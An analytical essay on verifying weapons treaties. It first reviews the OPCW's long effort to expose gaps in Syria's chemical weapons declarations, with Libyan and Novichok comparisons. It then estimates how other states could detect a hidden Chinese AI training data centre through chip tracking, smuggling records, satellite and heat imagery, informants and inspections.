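On 21 August 2013, during Syria's civil war, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit the rebel-held Damascus suburbs known as Ghouta. Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014* gives estimates of 1,144 to 1,466 deaths. The United States threatened air strikes. Russia, Assad's ally, proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September.

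Syria kept most of its nerve agent as separate ingredients, to be mixed shortly before use. The main ingredient for sarin was a liquid called DF. Because the war made it dangerous to destroy the chemicals in Syria, ships carried most of them out through the port of Latakia in the first half of 2014. An American ship neutralised the DF at sea, and plants in Europe and the United States destroyed the rest. Inspectors also confirmed the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria had declared.

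This was a considerable success in the middle of a war. But the inspectors were working from a list that Assad's government had written.

### How inspectors found the gaps

In April 2014 the OPCW set up a Declaration Assessment Team to check Syria's declaration. Its members questioned Syrian scientists and officers, compared their answers with documents, and took samples at the sites.

One basic check is a balance of materials. Suppose a plant received 100 tonnes of an ingredient, has 20 tonnes left, and needs two tonnes to make one tonne of nerve agent. It should have made 40 tonnes. If the state declares only 20, either 20 tonnes of agent are missing or the plant wasted or diverted some of the ingredient. A state can blame the gap on accidents, failed batches or tests, and Syria said it no longer had many of the records needed to confirm its figures.

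Syria had more trouble explaining the samples that inspectors collected. Around the end of 2014, inspectors took some at a military research site where Syria had declared no work on nerve agents, and laboratories found traces of two, sarin and VX. By July 2016 the team had analysed 122 samples from several places, and most of them suggested undeclared activity. The OPCW's director-general at the time, Ahmet Üzümcü, complained to members that Syria's new explanations often contradicted its earlier ones.

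Syria had amended its declaration 17 times by 2021. In 2014, for example, it added a plant for making ricin, a poison from castor beans. Syria usually corrected its account after inspectors had found something, which is more typical of a state that admits only what it has to than of a government slowly getting its records in order during a civil war.

The team also came to doubt Syria's claim that it had never made weapons at one of the declared plants. Evidence that inspectors had collected since 2014 indicated that the plant had produced nerve agents or filled munitions with them. In September 2020, inspectors sampled large storage containers at another site and found a pure chemical warfare agent that Syria had not declared.

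The number of open questions hardly changed, because inspectors kept raising new ones.

| Date | Issues raised since 2014 | Resolved | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | 22 | 3 | 19 |
| 2022 | 24 | 4 | 20 |
| Late 2024 | 26 | 7 | 19 |
| September 2026 | 26 | 7 | 19 |

From 2021, Syria refused a visa to the team's lead expert, which stopped full consultations for more than two years. An anonymous diplomat told Reuters that Assad's government had played "cat and mouse" with the inspectors for years, according to reporter.gr's *OPCW-Συρία*.

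No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection. The United States and its allies probably saw little point in one, since the Security Council's 2013 resolution already required Syria to give inspectors access to any site. Syria would have obstructed a challenge inspection in much the same way as it obstructed inspections under the resolution.

### Tracing the sarin at Khan Shaykhun

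The strongest evidence that Syria had kept nerve agents came from their use. On 4 April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the rebel-held town of Khan Shaykhun. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission investigated, but it could determine only whether anyone had used a chemical weapon, not who had used it.

Its members judged the town too dangerous to visit, so they could not verify the chain of custody (the record of everyone who held a sample before it reached the laboratory) for soil and metal that local people had collected from the crater. If that record has a gap, someone could have tampered with the sample. Investigators could vouch for samples from three victims because they attended the autopsies in Turkey. The Syrian government separately supplied material from the crater, and OPCW laboratories found sarin in that too. Assad's government had no obvious reason to fake evidence of sarin.

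A joint team from the United Nations and the OPCW, which did have the power to name those responsible, then tried to trace the sarin. Manufacturing leaves impurities that depend on the ingredients and the method, and the OPCW still had samples of the DF that Syria had surrendered in 2014. Laboratories found several unusual impurities in both those samples and the sarin from Khan Shaykhun. One of them, hexafluorophosphate, forms when DF is made with hydrogen fluoride, a corrosive gas that is very difficult to handle, so the sarin was more likely to have come from a chemical plant than a rebel workshop.

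In October 2017 the joint team said it was confident that the Syrian government was responsible. The impurities alone could not prove this, since someone might have stolen DF from a government store, so the team also relied on other evidence, including the shape of the crater, remains of a bomb and the presence of Syrian aircraft in the area. The impurities also could not show whether Syria had hidden the DF since 2013 or made it later by the same method.

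Three months later Reuters reported that laboratories had found the same markers in samples from Ghouta. Its sources were unnamed diplomats and scientists, and the OPCW did not publish the comparison.

### Douma and the power to assign blame

Russia vetoed the renewal of the joint team in November 2017. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted to let the organisation identify attackers itself, over the objections of Russia, China and others. The OPCW then formed the Investigation and Identification Team, which investigated the attack that killed 43 people in Douma, near Damascus, on 7 April that year.

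The weapon there was chlorine, which was harder to trace than sarin. The convention forbids using chlorine as a weapon, but waterworks and factories need it, so a country can legally own large amounts. Inspectors had no declared military stock to compare it with. The Fact-Finding Mission reached the site two weeks after the attack and examined two yellow gas cylinders, one lying over a hole in a roof and the other on a bed. Wood samples contained compounds that form when chlorine reacts with wood.

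In January 2023, the Investigation and Identification Team concluded that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders. It had studied videos, satellite images and witness statements, and asked outside specialists to model how the cylinders fell. The team had already blamed the Syrian air force for sarin and chlorine attacks at Ltamenah in March 2017 and for dropping chlorine on Saraqib in February 2018. Syria called the Saraqib finding "fabricated", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*.

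### The objections to these findings

Russia and Syria denied every charge. They claimed that rebels had set off a bomb on the ground at Khan Shaykhun, and criticised the joint team for not going there. The team's specialists replied that a heavy object falling at high speed best explained the crater, and that a bomb on the ground would have done more damage nearby. Syria also argued that its aircraft had not flown close enough to drop the bomb, but the specialists thought that a bomb released at the right height and speed could have covered the distance.

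According to the joint team's own report, hospitals recorded 57 patients as admitted before the attack, some of them at a hospital 125 km away. Somebody may have staged part of the evidence, or overwhelmed staff may have written down the wrong times. The team did not find out which. The records are a reason to distrust some of the witnesses, but they don't explain how sarin with the same impurities as Syria's stock got into the crater.

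The argument over Douma was more damaging to the OPCW because it came partly from inside. In 2019 someone leaked an assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector, who thought the cylinders were more likely to have been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. A second former inspector complained that managers had removed doubts from a draft report. The OPCW answered that neither man had seen all the evidence, much of which arrived after they had stopped working on the case. The later team considered whether the attack was staged, asked for evidence of staging and reported finding none. Its analysis is more complete than Henderson's, but the OPCW might have avoided much of the suspicion by publishing the technical disagreement at the time.

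Russia also argues that the treaty gives OPCW staff no authority to act as judges. The other side replies that the members granted this authority by the required two-thirds majority. The team can only report its findings, and governments decide whether to act on them.

Finally, Russia accuses the OPCW of bias. At the Security Council in September 2026, the Russian ambassador pointed out that armed groups had controlled much of Syria and that Islamic State had used chemical weapons, including at Marea in 2015 (UN, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). He is right about Marea, but OPCW investigators also blamed Islamic State for that attack, which undermines the charge of bias.

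### What inspectors have found since Assad fell

The new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, had fought Assad's government and promised to find and destroy any remaining chemical weapons. In March and April 2025 inspectors visited a dozen sites in and around Damascus, including parts of the research centre long suspected of running the weapons programme, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025).

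Assad's government had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW has information suggesting that more than 100 others may have been involved in Syria's chemical weapons programme. By January 2026, OPCW teams had visited 23 sites over eight trips, according to the UN's *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. At one site, they sampled decaying barrels buried in the soil and found a chemical warfare agent. Further samples contained a second agent. In May, the OPCW judged in *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) that Syria might have to declare at least four of the sites it had visited.

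Inspectors made the main discovery that month at several undeclared sites in what a UN (2026) summary describes as a triangle between Hama, Homs and Latakia. They found dozens of bombs and rockets, separately stored chemicals and thousands of pages of documents. The rockets were the type that hit Ghouta, and the bombs were M4000s, the type investigators had identified at Khan Shaykhun and Ltamenah.

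In June Syria declared the empty munitions, two storage sites, one more production facility and a chemical used to make nerve agents. In August inspectors watched 42 of the bombs being destroyed, the first verified destruction of Syrian chemical munitions since 2014.

| What inspectors suspected under Assad | What they had reported by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Undeclared munitions | Dozens of bombs and rockets |
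| Undeclared production of nerve agents | One more production facility and a chemical used in making nerve agents |
| Large undeclared quantities of chemical agents | Agents in buried barrels, but no large stock |
| More than 100 undeclared sites | A minority visited, with weapons or related material at several |

The inspectors were right that Assad's government had hidden weapons and at least one production site. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reports that Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's director-general, said the discovery confirmed what his staff had been reporting since 2014. It is still unknown whether they were also right about the scale. Reuters reported in 2017 that about 2,000 chemical bomb casings were unaccounted for. Syria claimed it had converted them into ordinary bombs and then used or destroyed them. The 42 bombs destroyed in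 August are about 2% of that number. The other casings may be at sites that nobody has searched, or Syria may have been telling the truth about most of them.

A suspected site that is empty today may still have held chemical weapons. Assad's forces had years to move or use what was there, and Israel bombed suspected chemical weapons sites in December 2024 to keep the contents from the new rulers. Near Aleppo, 75 undeclared gas cylinders disappeared after Syria had reported them to the OPCW, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Arms Control Today he doubts the country will ever have "a 100-percent accurate declaration". He blamed the air strikes and the wider war, which forced inspectors to leave Syria for several weeks from 17 March.

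Russia still doubts that the finds are tied to Assad, and its UN ambassador asked for "clear, verifiable evidence," according to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026). The new government has a motive to blame its predecessor and wants sanctions relief and foreign aid. But OPCW staff examined the weapons themselves, and Assad's forces held the Latakia coast throughout the war. The OPCW could strengthen its case by publishing documents that show which units kept the weapons.

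China has also been impatient with the investigation. Its delegate told the Security Council in June that the matter should be "swiftly brought to a close" so that Syria could spend its resources on rebuilding, according to a UN record of the meeting. But ending the search before inspectors have visited most of the suspected sites could leave weapons for looters to find.

The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July. Members had suspended them in 2021 over the chemical attacks, the first time they had done this to a member, AP (2026) reported. In October, Syria and the OPCW discussed a plan for closing the case. Syria's foreign minister said then that 18 people accused over the attacks were in custody and would soon appear in court, according to ABC Color's *Siria y la OPAQ trabajan en una hoja de ruta* (2026).

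In late November, Sabrina Dallafior, who now leads the OPCW, told its annual conference that a team had identified more equipment early that month, probably for making or using chemical weapons, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. Syria has handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents. It also announced the destruction of a first chemical missile, according to the Syrian state news agency report *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026). The OPCW's shortage of money may harm its work in Syria less than its work elsewhere, because a separate trust fund covers the expected cost of its Syrian missions through 2027.

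None of the 19 open issues has been resolved since Assad fell, even though the new government is cooperating. The new government didn't build the programme, so it has to work out what existed from papers, ruins and former staff, as the inspectors do.

### Libya's hidden mustard gas

Libya also revealed hidden chemical weapons after a change of government. Muammar Gaddafi's government joined the convention in 2004 and declared about 25 tonnes of mustard gas, which blisters the skin and lungs, along with ingredients for other agents. Inspectors watched Libya crush more than 3,500 empty bombs that year. Libya had destroyed about half of the mustard gas when equipment failed and the 2011 uprising began.

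In November 2011, a month after rebels killed Gaddafi, Libya's new authorities declared a second stock, which included several hundred artillery shells filled with mustard gas. Inspectors confirmed the find in January 2012, and Libya finished destroying its mustard gas, including the filled shells, two years later.

Libya's hidden stock was small but more usable than its declared one, because Gaddafi's government had kept the declared mustard gas in containers and destroyed the bombs for delivering it. Nothing public suggests that the OPCW suspected a hidden stock before 2011. Contradictory samples and a series of attacks alerted inspectors in Syria, whereas Gaddafi's government left its shells unused in storage.

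### Novichok after Russia's disarmament

On 27 September 2017 the OPCW announced that Russia had finished destroying its declared stockpile of nearly 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. Just over five months later, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. They survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that July after spraying herself from a discarded perfume bottle containing the same poison.

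British scientists identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists began to develop in the 1970s. OPCW laboratories confirmed this from samples that the organisation's own staff had collected, and noted that the agent was very pure. They did not say who had made it. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence. Its police had reconstructed the movements of two officers and found traces of the agent in their London hotel room. Russia denied involvement and suggested that Britain or another Western country could have made the poison.

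Other countries could produce a small amount, so the chemistry alone doesn't identify Russia. The case depends on the police evidence and the choice of victim as well. Britain also accuses Russia of poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok in 2020, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

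Russia never declared a Novichok programme, although Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in it, began to expose it in 1991. The treaty banned the agents as weapons, because it forbids any toxic chemical intended for harm, but its schedules didn't list them until 2020, so routine industrial declarations didn't cover them by name. The perfume bottle held only a few millilitres. Inspectors can verify that 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons were burned, but they have almost no chance of finding a laboratory that makes a few grams.

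### Early suspicion and late proof

Inspectors reliably destroyed what Syria, Libya and Russia declared. They did much less well with what the three governments left out.

| Country | Declared stock | First public sign of an omission | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syria | Destroyed by 2016 | Traces at a research site, reported in 2015 | Use of sarin in 2017, hidden munitions in 2026 |
| Libya | Destroyed by 2018 | None before the 2011 uprising | The new government's declaration in 2011 |
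| Russia | Destroyed by 2017 | A chemist's disclosures from 1991 | Strong evidence from Salisbury in 2018, which Russia disputes |

Suspicions that Syria's declaration was incomplete arose within about a year, but inspectors did not recover the hidden weapons until more than 11 years after they found the first traces. Better laboratories would not have shortened that delay much, because the inspectors needed to search freely. Assad's government could prevent that because Russia protected him in the Security Council. The United States bombed Syrian military sites after Khan Shaykhun and again, with Britain and France, after Douma, but neither bombing led to an honest declaration.

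The 2013 deal probably still saved lives. It removed hundreds of tonnes of ingredients for nerve agents, and no later chemical attack in Syria killed nearly as many people as the one on Ghouta. Assad's forces turned mainly to chlorine, which is far less deadly. But they kept enough of the nerve agent ingredients to attack Khan Shaykhun, and for years the deal's apparent success made it easier for governments to treat the gaps in the declaration as a technical matter.

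## How a secret Chinese AI project could be detected

Other countries would have to look for a secret AI project's chips, buildings, electricity supply and staff, because it would leave nothing like the traces of Syria's nerve agents, which laboratories could identify years later. Suppose China signs a treaty capping training compute but keeps a hidden data centre with 100,000 AI chips.

A site of that size would be a serious violation. If the chips were H100s working at half their maximum speed, they would exceed the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 operations in less than six hours. In 100 days they could perform about 4 × 10^26 operations, roughly a hundred times the number used to train DeepSeek-R1.

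### How big the site would be

xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, is the best guide to how much power a secret project would need. According to the Federation of American Scientists study *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, Colossus had 200,000 chips in 2025 and an expected capacity of about 300 MW. That is 1.5 kW per chip, including cooling, so 100,000 similar chips would need about 150 MW.

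Newer chips use more power but also do more work. The conversions in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report on chip smuggling, imply that Nvidia's B200 does the work of about 2.5 H100s. The table assumes that each B200 uses 2 kW, including cooling.

| Hidden chips | Computing power, in H100s | Electricity needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 100,000 | 150 MW |
| 100,000 B200s | 250,000 | 200 MW |
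| 40,000 B200s | 100,000 | 80 MW |

With B200s, China could therefore hide the same computing power in a site that needs about half the electricity. Chinese chips are less efficient, so they would need more electricity. Meta has announced a 1,000 MW data centre called Hyperion, so even the 200 MW site would be small compared with the largest that companies are planning.

### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect tracking chips to be a more reliable way to detect a hidden data centre than searching for the building. A state can disguise a building or divide the work among several, but it still has to obtain the chips. One company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN (2025).

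Inspectors could record new chips as they leave the factory and check that they reach a declared data centre. The IAEA did something similar with centrifuge parts in Iran, where missing parts would have pointed to a secret plant. Chips that companies sold before the treaty would be harder to account for. Nvidia has disclosed that by October 2025 it had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation. Epoch AI compares this disclosure with its own estimate, based on Nvidia's revenue and prices. But if 100,000 chips were missing, they would be only 1.4% of those 7 million, and an estimate of this kind is too rough to reveal such a small gap. Inspectors would need delivery records for individual customers and would then have to visit them.

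Comparing a company's chip imports with the chips found at its sites has already raised one suspicion. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, or the count may have been incomplete.

In future, chips could also report their location. A chip would answer signals from servers in known places, and its response time would show roughly how far away it was. Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the answers. This method also needs new chips or additional hardware, so it would not find chips that China had hidden before the treaty.

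### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have brought in large numbers anyway. Smuggled chips are the most likely to be missing from any official count. Epoch AI added up the allegations in court cases and newspaper investigations and found that they covered chips with the combined peak speed of nearly 300,000 H100s. In the largest case, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that sent many of them on to China.

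Epoch AI made two estimates to account for smuggling that nobody has noticed. One starts from chips that disappeared outside China, and the other from the number of dealers inside China and how much they sell. Combining them, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total AI computing power. It is 90% confident that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

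Much of this uncertainty comes from not knowing what share of chip smuggling becomes public. Epoch AI assumes about 25% but allows for 10% to 80%. It based the assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chip smuggling.

Other estimates are similar. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. H100-equivalents are also an imperfect unit because, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points out, a chip's usefulness depends on its memory and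 software too.

Public records show only a small part of the trade in restricted chips. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese procurement records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months. It also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Investigators followed Abdul Qadeer Khan's centrifuge sales in a similar way, through his customers and suppliers. A secret military project would be unlikely to seek chips through public tenders, but its suppliers might still keep invoices.

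If Epoch AI's central estimate is right, China has enough smuggled chips for six sites like the hypothetical one. Most of these chips are probably in ordinary commercial use, so the government would have to collect them from many owners for a secret project, which would create more witnesses. A treaty could offer an amnesty for smuggled chips that China declared at the start. Without an amnesty, China would have a reason to leave them out of its declaration even if it planned to keep to the cap, and inspectors who later found them could mistake old smuggling for a secret AI project.

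### Chips made in China

Chips made in China will leave a larger gap in detection as the country's chip industry grows. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated the advanced-chip capacity of SMIC, China's main chipmaker, at 45,000 silicon wafers a month by the end of 2025, and expected it to reach 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

Suppose each wafer yields 30 working AI processors and 2.5 of them match one H100. Equipping the hidden site would then take about 8,300 wafers, or roughly four days of SMIC's advanced production at the 2026 rate. SMIC's actual output of AI chips is far lower than this rate implies, because it also makes phone processors and because AI chips need special memory that China struggles to produce. Even so, a small false entry in the factory's accounts could hide a lot of computing power.

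The United States has no sales records for these chips, so inspectors would need to be at the factories, as American inspectors were outside a Soviet missile plant under the INF Treaty. They would have to check how many wafers went in, how many chips came out and how many were faulty, because a factory could report good chips as scrap. They would also have to look for undeclared factories, which should be easier to find than data centres because chipmaking needs rare machines from a few foreign suppliers.

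### A model of what could stay hidden

In a proposal for an AI agreement, the AI Futures Project, a group of American forecasters, modelled a secret Chinese programme. The group thinks inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who helped write the proposal. The group calculates that a programme using the remaining 1.5% would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

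The size of the 1.5% depends on whether it refers to China's chips or the world's. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and the world about 22 million. On those figures, 1.5% of China's total would be about 30,000, less than a third of the number at the hypothetical site, while 1.5% of the world's would be about 330,000, or about a sixth of everything China had.

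The model also assumes that the United States makes good decisions throughout, including tightening control of chips before the treaty begins. If the treaty began with today's records, more chips could be missing. The ten-year estimate is even less certain, because it depends on how fast AI can improve itself and how much the hidden programme could learn from work done elsewhere.

### Searching for the building

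Satellite pictures are good for following the construction of a known data centre but poor for finding an unknown one, according to FAS. The main hall can look like a warehouse. Rows of backup generators, large cooling fans and a new electrical substation help identify a data centre, but designs vary, and some cooling equipment is indoors. Analysts had the same trouble at Al Kibar, where Syria hid its reactor inside a plain building.

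Pictures also give only a rough idea of a site's size. Analysts who counted the cooling equipment at Colossus estimated its power at 200 to 500 MW. With the same margin of error, they might estimate the hypothetical site's power at 100 to 250 MW, which would mean about 67,000 to 167,000 chips.

Analysts can see much more once they know where to look. In April 2025, photographs from an aircraft showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, where xAI had been offered permits for 15. Pictures taken during construction can also show where the racks of chips will go. A new data centre usually takes 18 to 30 months to build, which gives analysts time to spot it in satellite images. But China could save time by using an existing building. In 2024 xAI installed its first 100,000 chips in a former factory in about four months.

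Heat is harder to disguise, because chips turn almost all their electricity into heat and the site would have to get rid of about 150 MW of it. In March 2026, the company SatVu launched a satellite that can take thermal pictures with a resolution of 3.5 metres, and FAS expects it to show useful detail at data centres. To hide the heat, China could release some of it into a river or put the site next to a steelworks.

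National electricity statistics would be little help. A 150 MW site running all year would use about 1.3 TWh, which is less than 1/7,000 of China's consumption and about as much as a small aluminium smelter uses. Local data on power lines and substations would be more useful, if other countries could get it. Iraq buried the power line to its calutron plant at Tarmiya so that the line would not reveal the plant. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study has measured how often monitoring power use raises false alarms.

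One public claim about a secret site illustrates these limits. Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, suggests in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that a military complex under construction in south-west Beijing might hide a data centre for building artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most mental work as well as people. He notes that the complex covers about 1,500 acres, shows signs of underground construction and is near a lake that could provide cooling and mask some of the heat.

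But Webster says there is no public evidence of large AI computing facilities there, and calls his own check preliminary and non-specialist. He adds that China would try to conceal the evidence if it had such a programme. The same would be true of any large military site in China, so this is no reason to suspect this one in particular. Analysts made a similar mistake over Iraq in 2003, when they treated missing evidence as a sign of concealment. A new high-voltage connection or unexplained heat would be a better reason for suspicion, though an underground command centre also needs electricity.

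### Staff, messages and informants

A secret project would need people who know how to train large models, and few people do. Other governments could watch for well-known researchers who stop publishing, leave their companies or no longer travel. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that they were working on a bomb. China could avoid giving this clue by letting its researchers publish harmless work, or by using less famous researchers.

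Intercepted messages might reveal orders for equipment, complaints about power supply or instructions to keep a site out of a declaration. American agencies relied partly on intercepts to follow China's missile exports to Pakistan. Intercepts work less well against staff who meet in person and use a closed network. Analysts may also fail to recognise what they are reading, as American analysts at first did after the Sverdlovsk accident.

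An informant could explain what a building is for and who approved it. The UN brief recommends protecting whistleblowers at AI companies, but foreign protection would not help an engineer who was still in China. If defections were as rare as they were at Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, an AI project with 1,000 staff would have less than a 1% chance of losing a senior scientist to the West in three years. The real chance is probably higher, because Chinese engineers have more contact with foreigners than Soviet weapons scientists did.

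AI may also make informants harder to recruit and protect. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, predicts that AI will help counterintelligence services watch foreign intelligence officers, though it also describes limits to what AI can do. It warns that people who fabricate intelligence may use AI too. A false informant with convincing documents could cause the kind of mistake that Curveball did before the invasion of Iraq.

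### Inspecting declared data centres

Visits to declared sites would make a hidden site harder to supply, though they would not reveal it directly. Inspectors could count the chips and install cameras to catch anyone removing them. But Iraq passed similar checks on its declared nuclear material while it ran a secret programme.

Inspectors would also have to check that nobody was using the declared chips to train a forbidden model. A working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, proposes devices that record the data passing through a data centre's network and give inspectors only a hash, a short code calculated from the data. The hash doesn't reveal the data, but if someone changes the data later, they will no longer match the hash. Inspectors later choose records at random, and the operator has to supply the original data to a sealed computer that reports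 only whether the work was permitted.

A few hundred random checks could be enough. If 1% of the records came from forbidden training, 300 checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. This assumes that the records are complete and that the sealed computer can recognise forbidden work. Technical errors will also occur, and according to the draft, an agreement would quickly collapse if inspectors treated every one as a violation.

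Watching a centre's power use and network traffic from outside would reveal fewer secrets but be easier to fool. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training from such signals with 95% accuracy when operators were cooperating. Nobody has systematically tested it against operators trying to disguise their work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s *Summary* (2026) also says that indirect methods are hard to protect against a determined cheater.

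Human inspectors could start work before new equipment is ready. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that they could work inside AI companies and examine the workloads that use the most computing power. They would see far more than a network device would, including trade secrets, which is one reason both countries might refuse to admit them.

Researchers who have studied the problem in detail are more hopeful than critics who say AI limits cannot be verified. Baker's 2023 study of nuclear verification concluded that, with enough preparation, the problems of verifying AI limits could become about as manageable as those arms control has already overcome. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think states could not verify rules on computing in data centres today but could after about five years of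 serious effort. They reached this view while assuming that AI methods improve fast and that developers can spread training over many sites with little loss. They are much less hopeful about rules for AI in weapons, because armies would not want to reveal how the weapons work.

These forecasts depend on equipment that mostly doesn't exist yet. Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware and found that the ones a treaty would need most were the least developed. One is a meter inside the chip that counts its operations. Chip companies might take 18 months to four years to develop it, and it would take another four years to become widespread.

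### Spreading the work over several sites

China could divide the chips among 20 sites with 5,000 each instead of building one large site. Each site would need about 7.5 MW, far below the 50 to 100 MW at which the FAS methods start to work well. The sites would have to exchange data constantly during training, which slows it, but better training methods are reducing the slowdown.

Spreading the work also creates more places where the project could be discovered. If each of the 20 sites independently had a 5% chance of discovery in a year, the chance of at least one being found would be 64%. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that inspectors who visit one site may find connections to the others, even if the operators disguise their traffic. It considers long-term secrecy highly unlikely if inspectors can visit suspected sites. Such visits may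 not happen, however, since the Chemical Weapons Convention lets governments request them and none ever has.

### Combining weak clues

None of these methods is reliable alone, but several together could be. For example, if chip records, smuggling investigations, satellites, intercepts and informants each had an independent 20% chance of exposing the hidden site in a year, the chance that all five would miss it would be 0.8^5, or 33%, so the chance of detection would be 67%. Over two years it would rise to 89%.

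In practice, the sources' chances of success are correlated, because good security makes a project harder to detect by any method. Suppose a project is equally likely to be secure or careless, and each source has a 5% chance of detecting a secure project and a 35% chance of detecting a careless one. Each source's average chance is still 20%, but the chance that at least one of them detects the project is lower than if they were independent.

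| How the five sources are related | Detected within one year | Detected within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 67% | 89% |
| All affected by the project's security | 56% | 69% |
| All dependent on the same lead | 20% | 36% |

If China guarded the project well, as it probably would for something so important, the chance of detecting it in the first year would be only 23% in this example. The most useful additional source is therefore one that works even when the others fail. Chip records might still work if they came from Taiwan or the Netherlands, where Chinese security services have less control.

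The other countries would also have to decide how seriously to take an alarm. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that China is cheating, and that each year their sources together have a 67% chance of detecting cheating if it is happening and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm if it is not. An alarm would raise the probability of cheating to about 63%, while a year without one would lower it to about 8%. An alarm would justify an urgent request for an inspection but would be a poor reason to bomb the suspected site. If inspectors visited the site, had a 90% chance of recognising a real one and found nothing, the probability would fall to 14%.

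Adding sources doesn't help if each produces its own false alarms. If each of the five sources independently raised a false alarm in 10% of the years when China wasn't cheating, at least one would do so in 41% of those years. An alarm would then raise the probability of cheating only from 20% to 29%.

### How AI differs from nuclear material

Some of the methods that worked against nuclear programmes would fail against AI.

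| | Secret nuclear programme | Secret AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Traces | Radioactive particles that can last for decades | No distinctive radiation or chemicals |
| Essential supplies | Uranium, which many countries mine | Advanced chips from a few makers |
| Electricity | Less than 1 MW for a small centrifuge plant | About 150 MW for 100,000 H100s |
| Product | Bombs, each needing its own material | A file that anyone with access can copy |
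| Needed for the same result later | About the same amount of material | Fewer operations each year |

The lack of physical traces from AI training matters most after a cheater has had time to clean up. Inspectors found uranium at Varamin about 16 years after Iran cleared the site, but an empty hall that once held AI chips would look like any other hall with a large power supply. Seizing the chips after training would not remove the finished model, so inspectors need to find the project before training ends.

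In other ways, a hidden AI project is easier to detect than a hidden nuclear one. It needs far more electricity than a centrifuge plant, and a state that doesn't make its own advanced chips has few places to get them. It also needs skilled people for as long as it develops new models, whereas a small staff can store a finished bomb. Chips also fail and become outdated, so a project lasting years would probably need new deliveries, each of which could expose it.

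Electricity use will become less helpful for detecting a secret project as AI methods improve. If efficiency triples each year, the rate cited in the draft treaty, then three years from now about 3,700 chips could do the work that takes 100,000 today. They would need less than 6 MW and could fit in an ordinary office building. A ban on research might slow this progress, but inspectors would still have to account for fewer chips each year.
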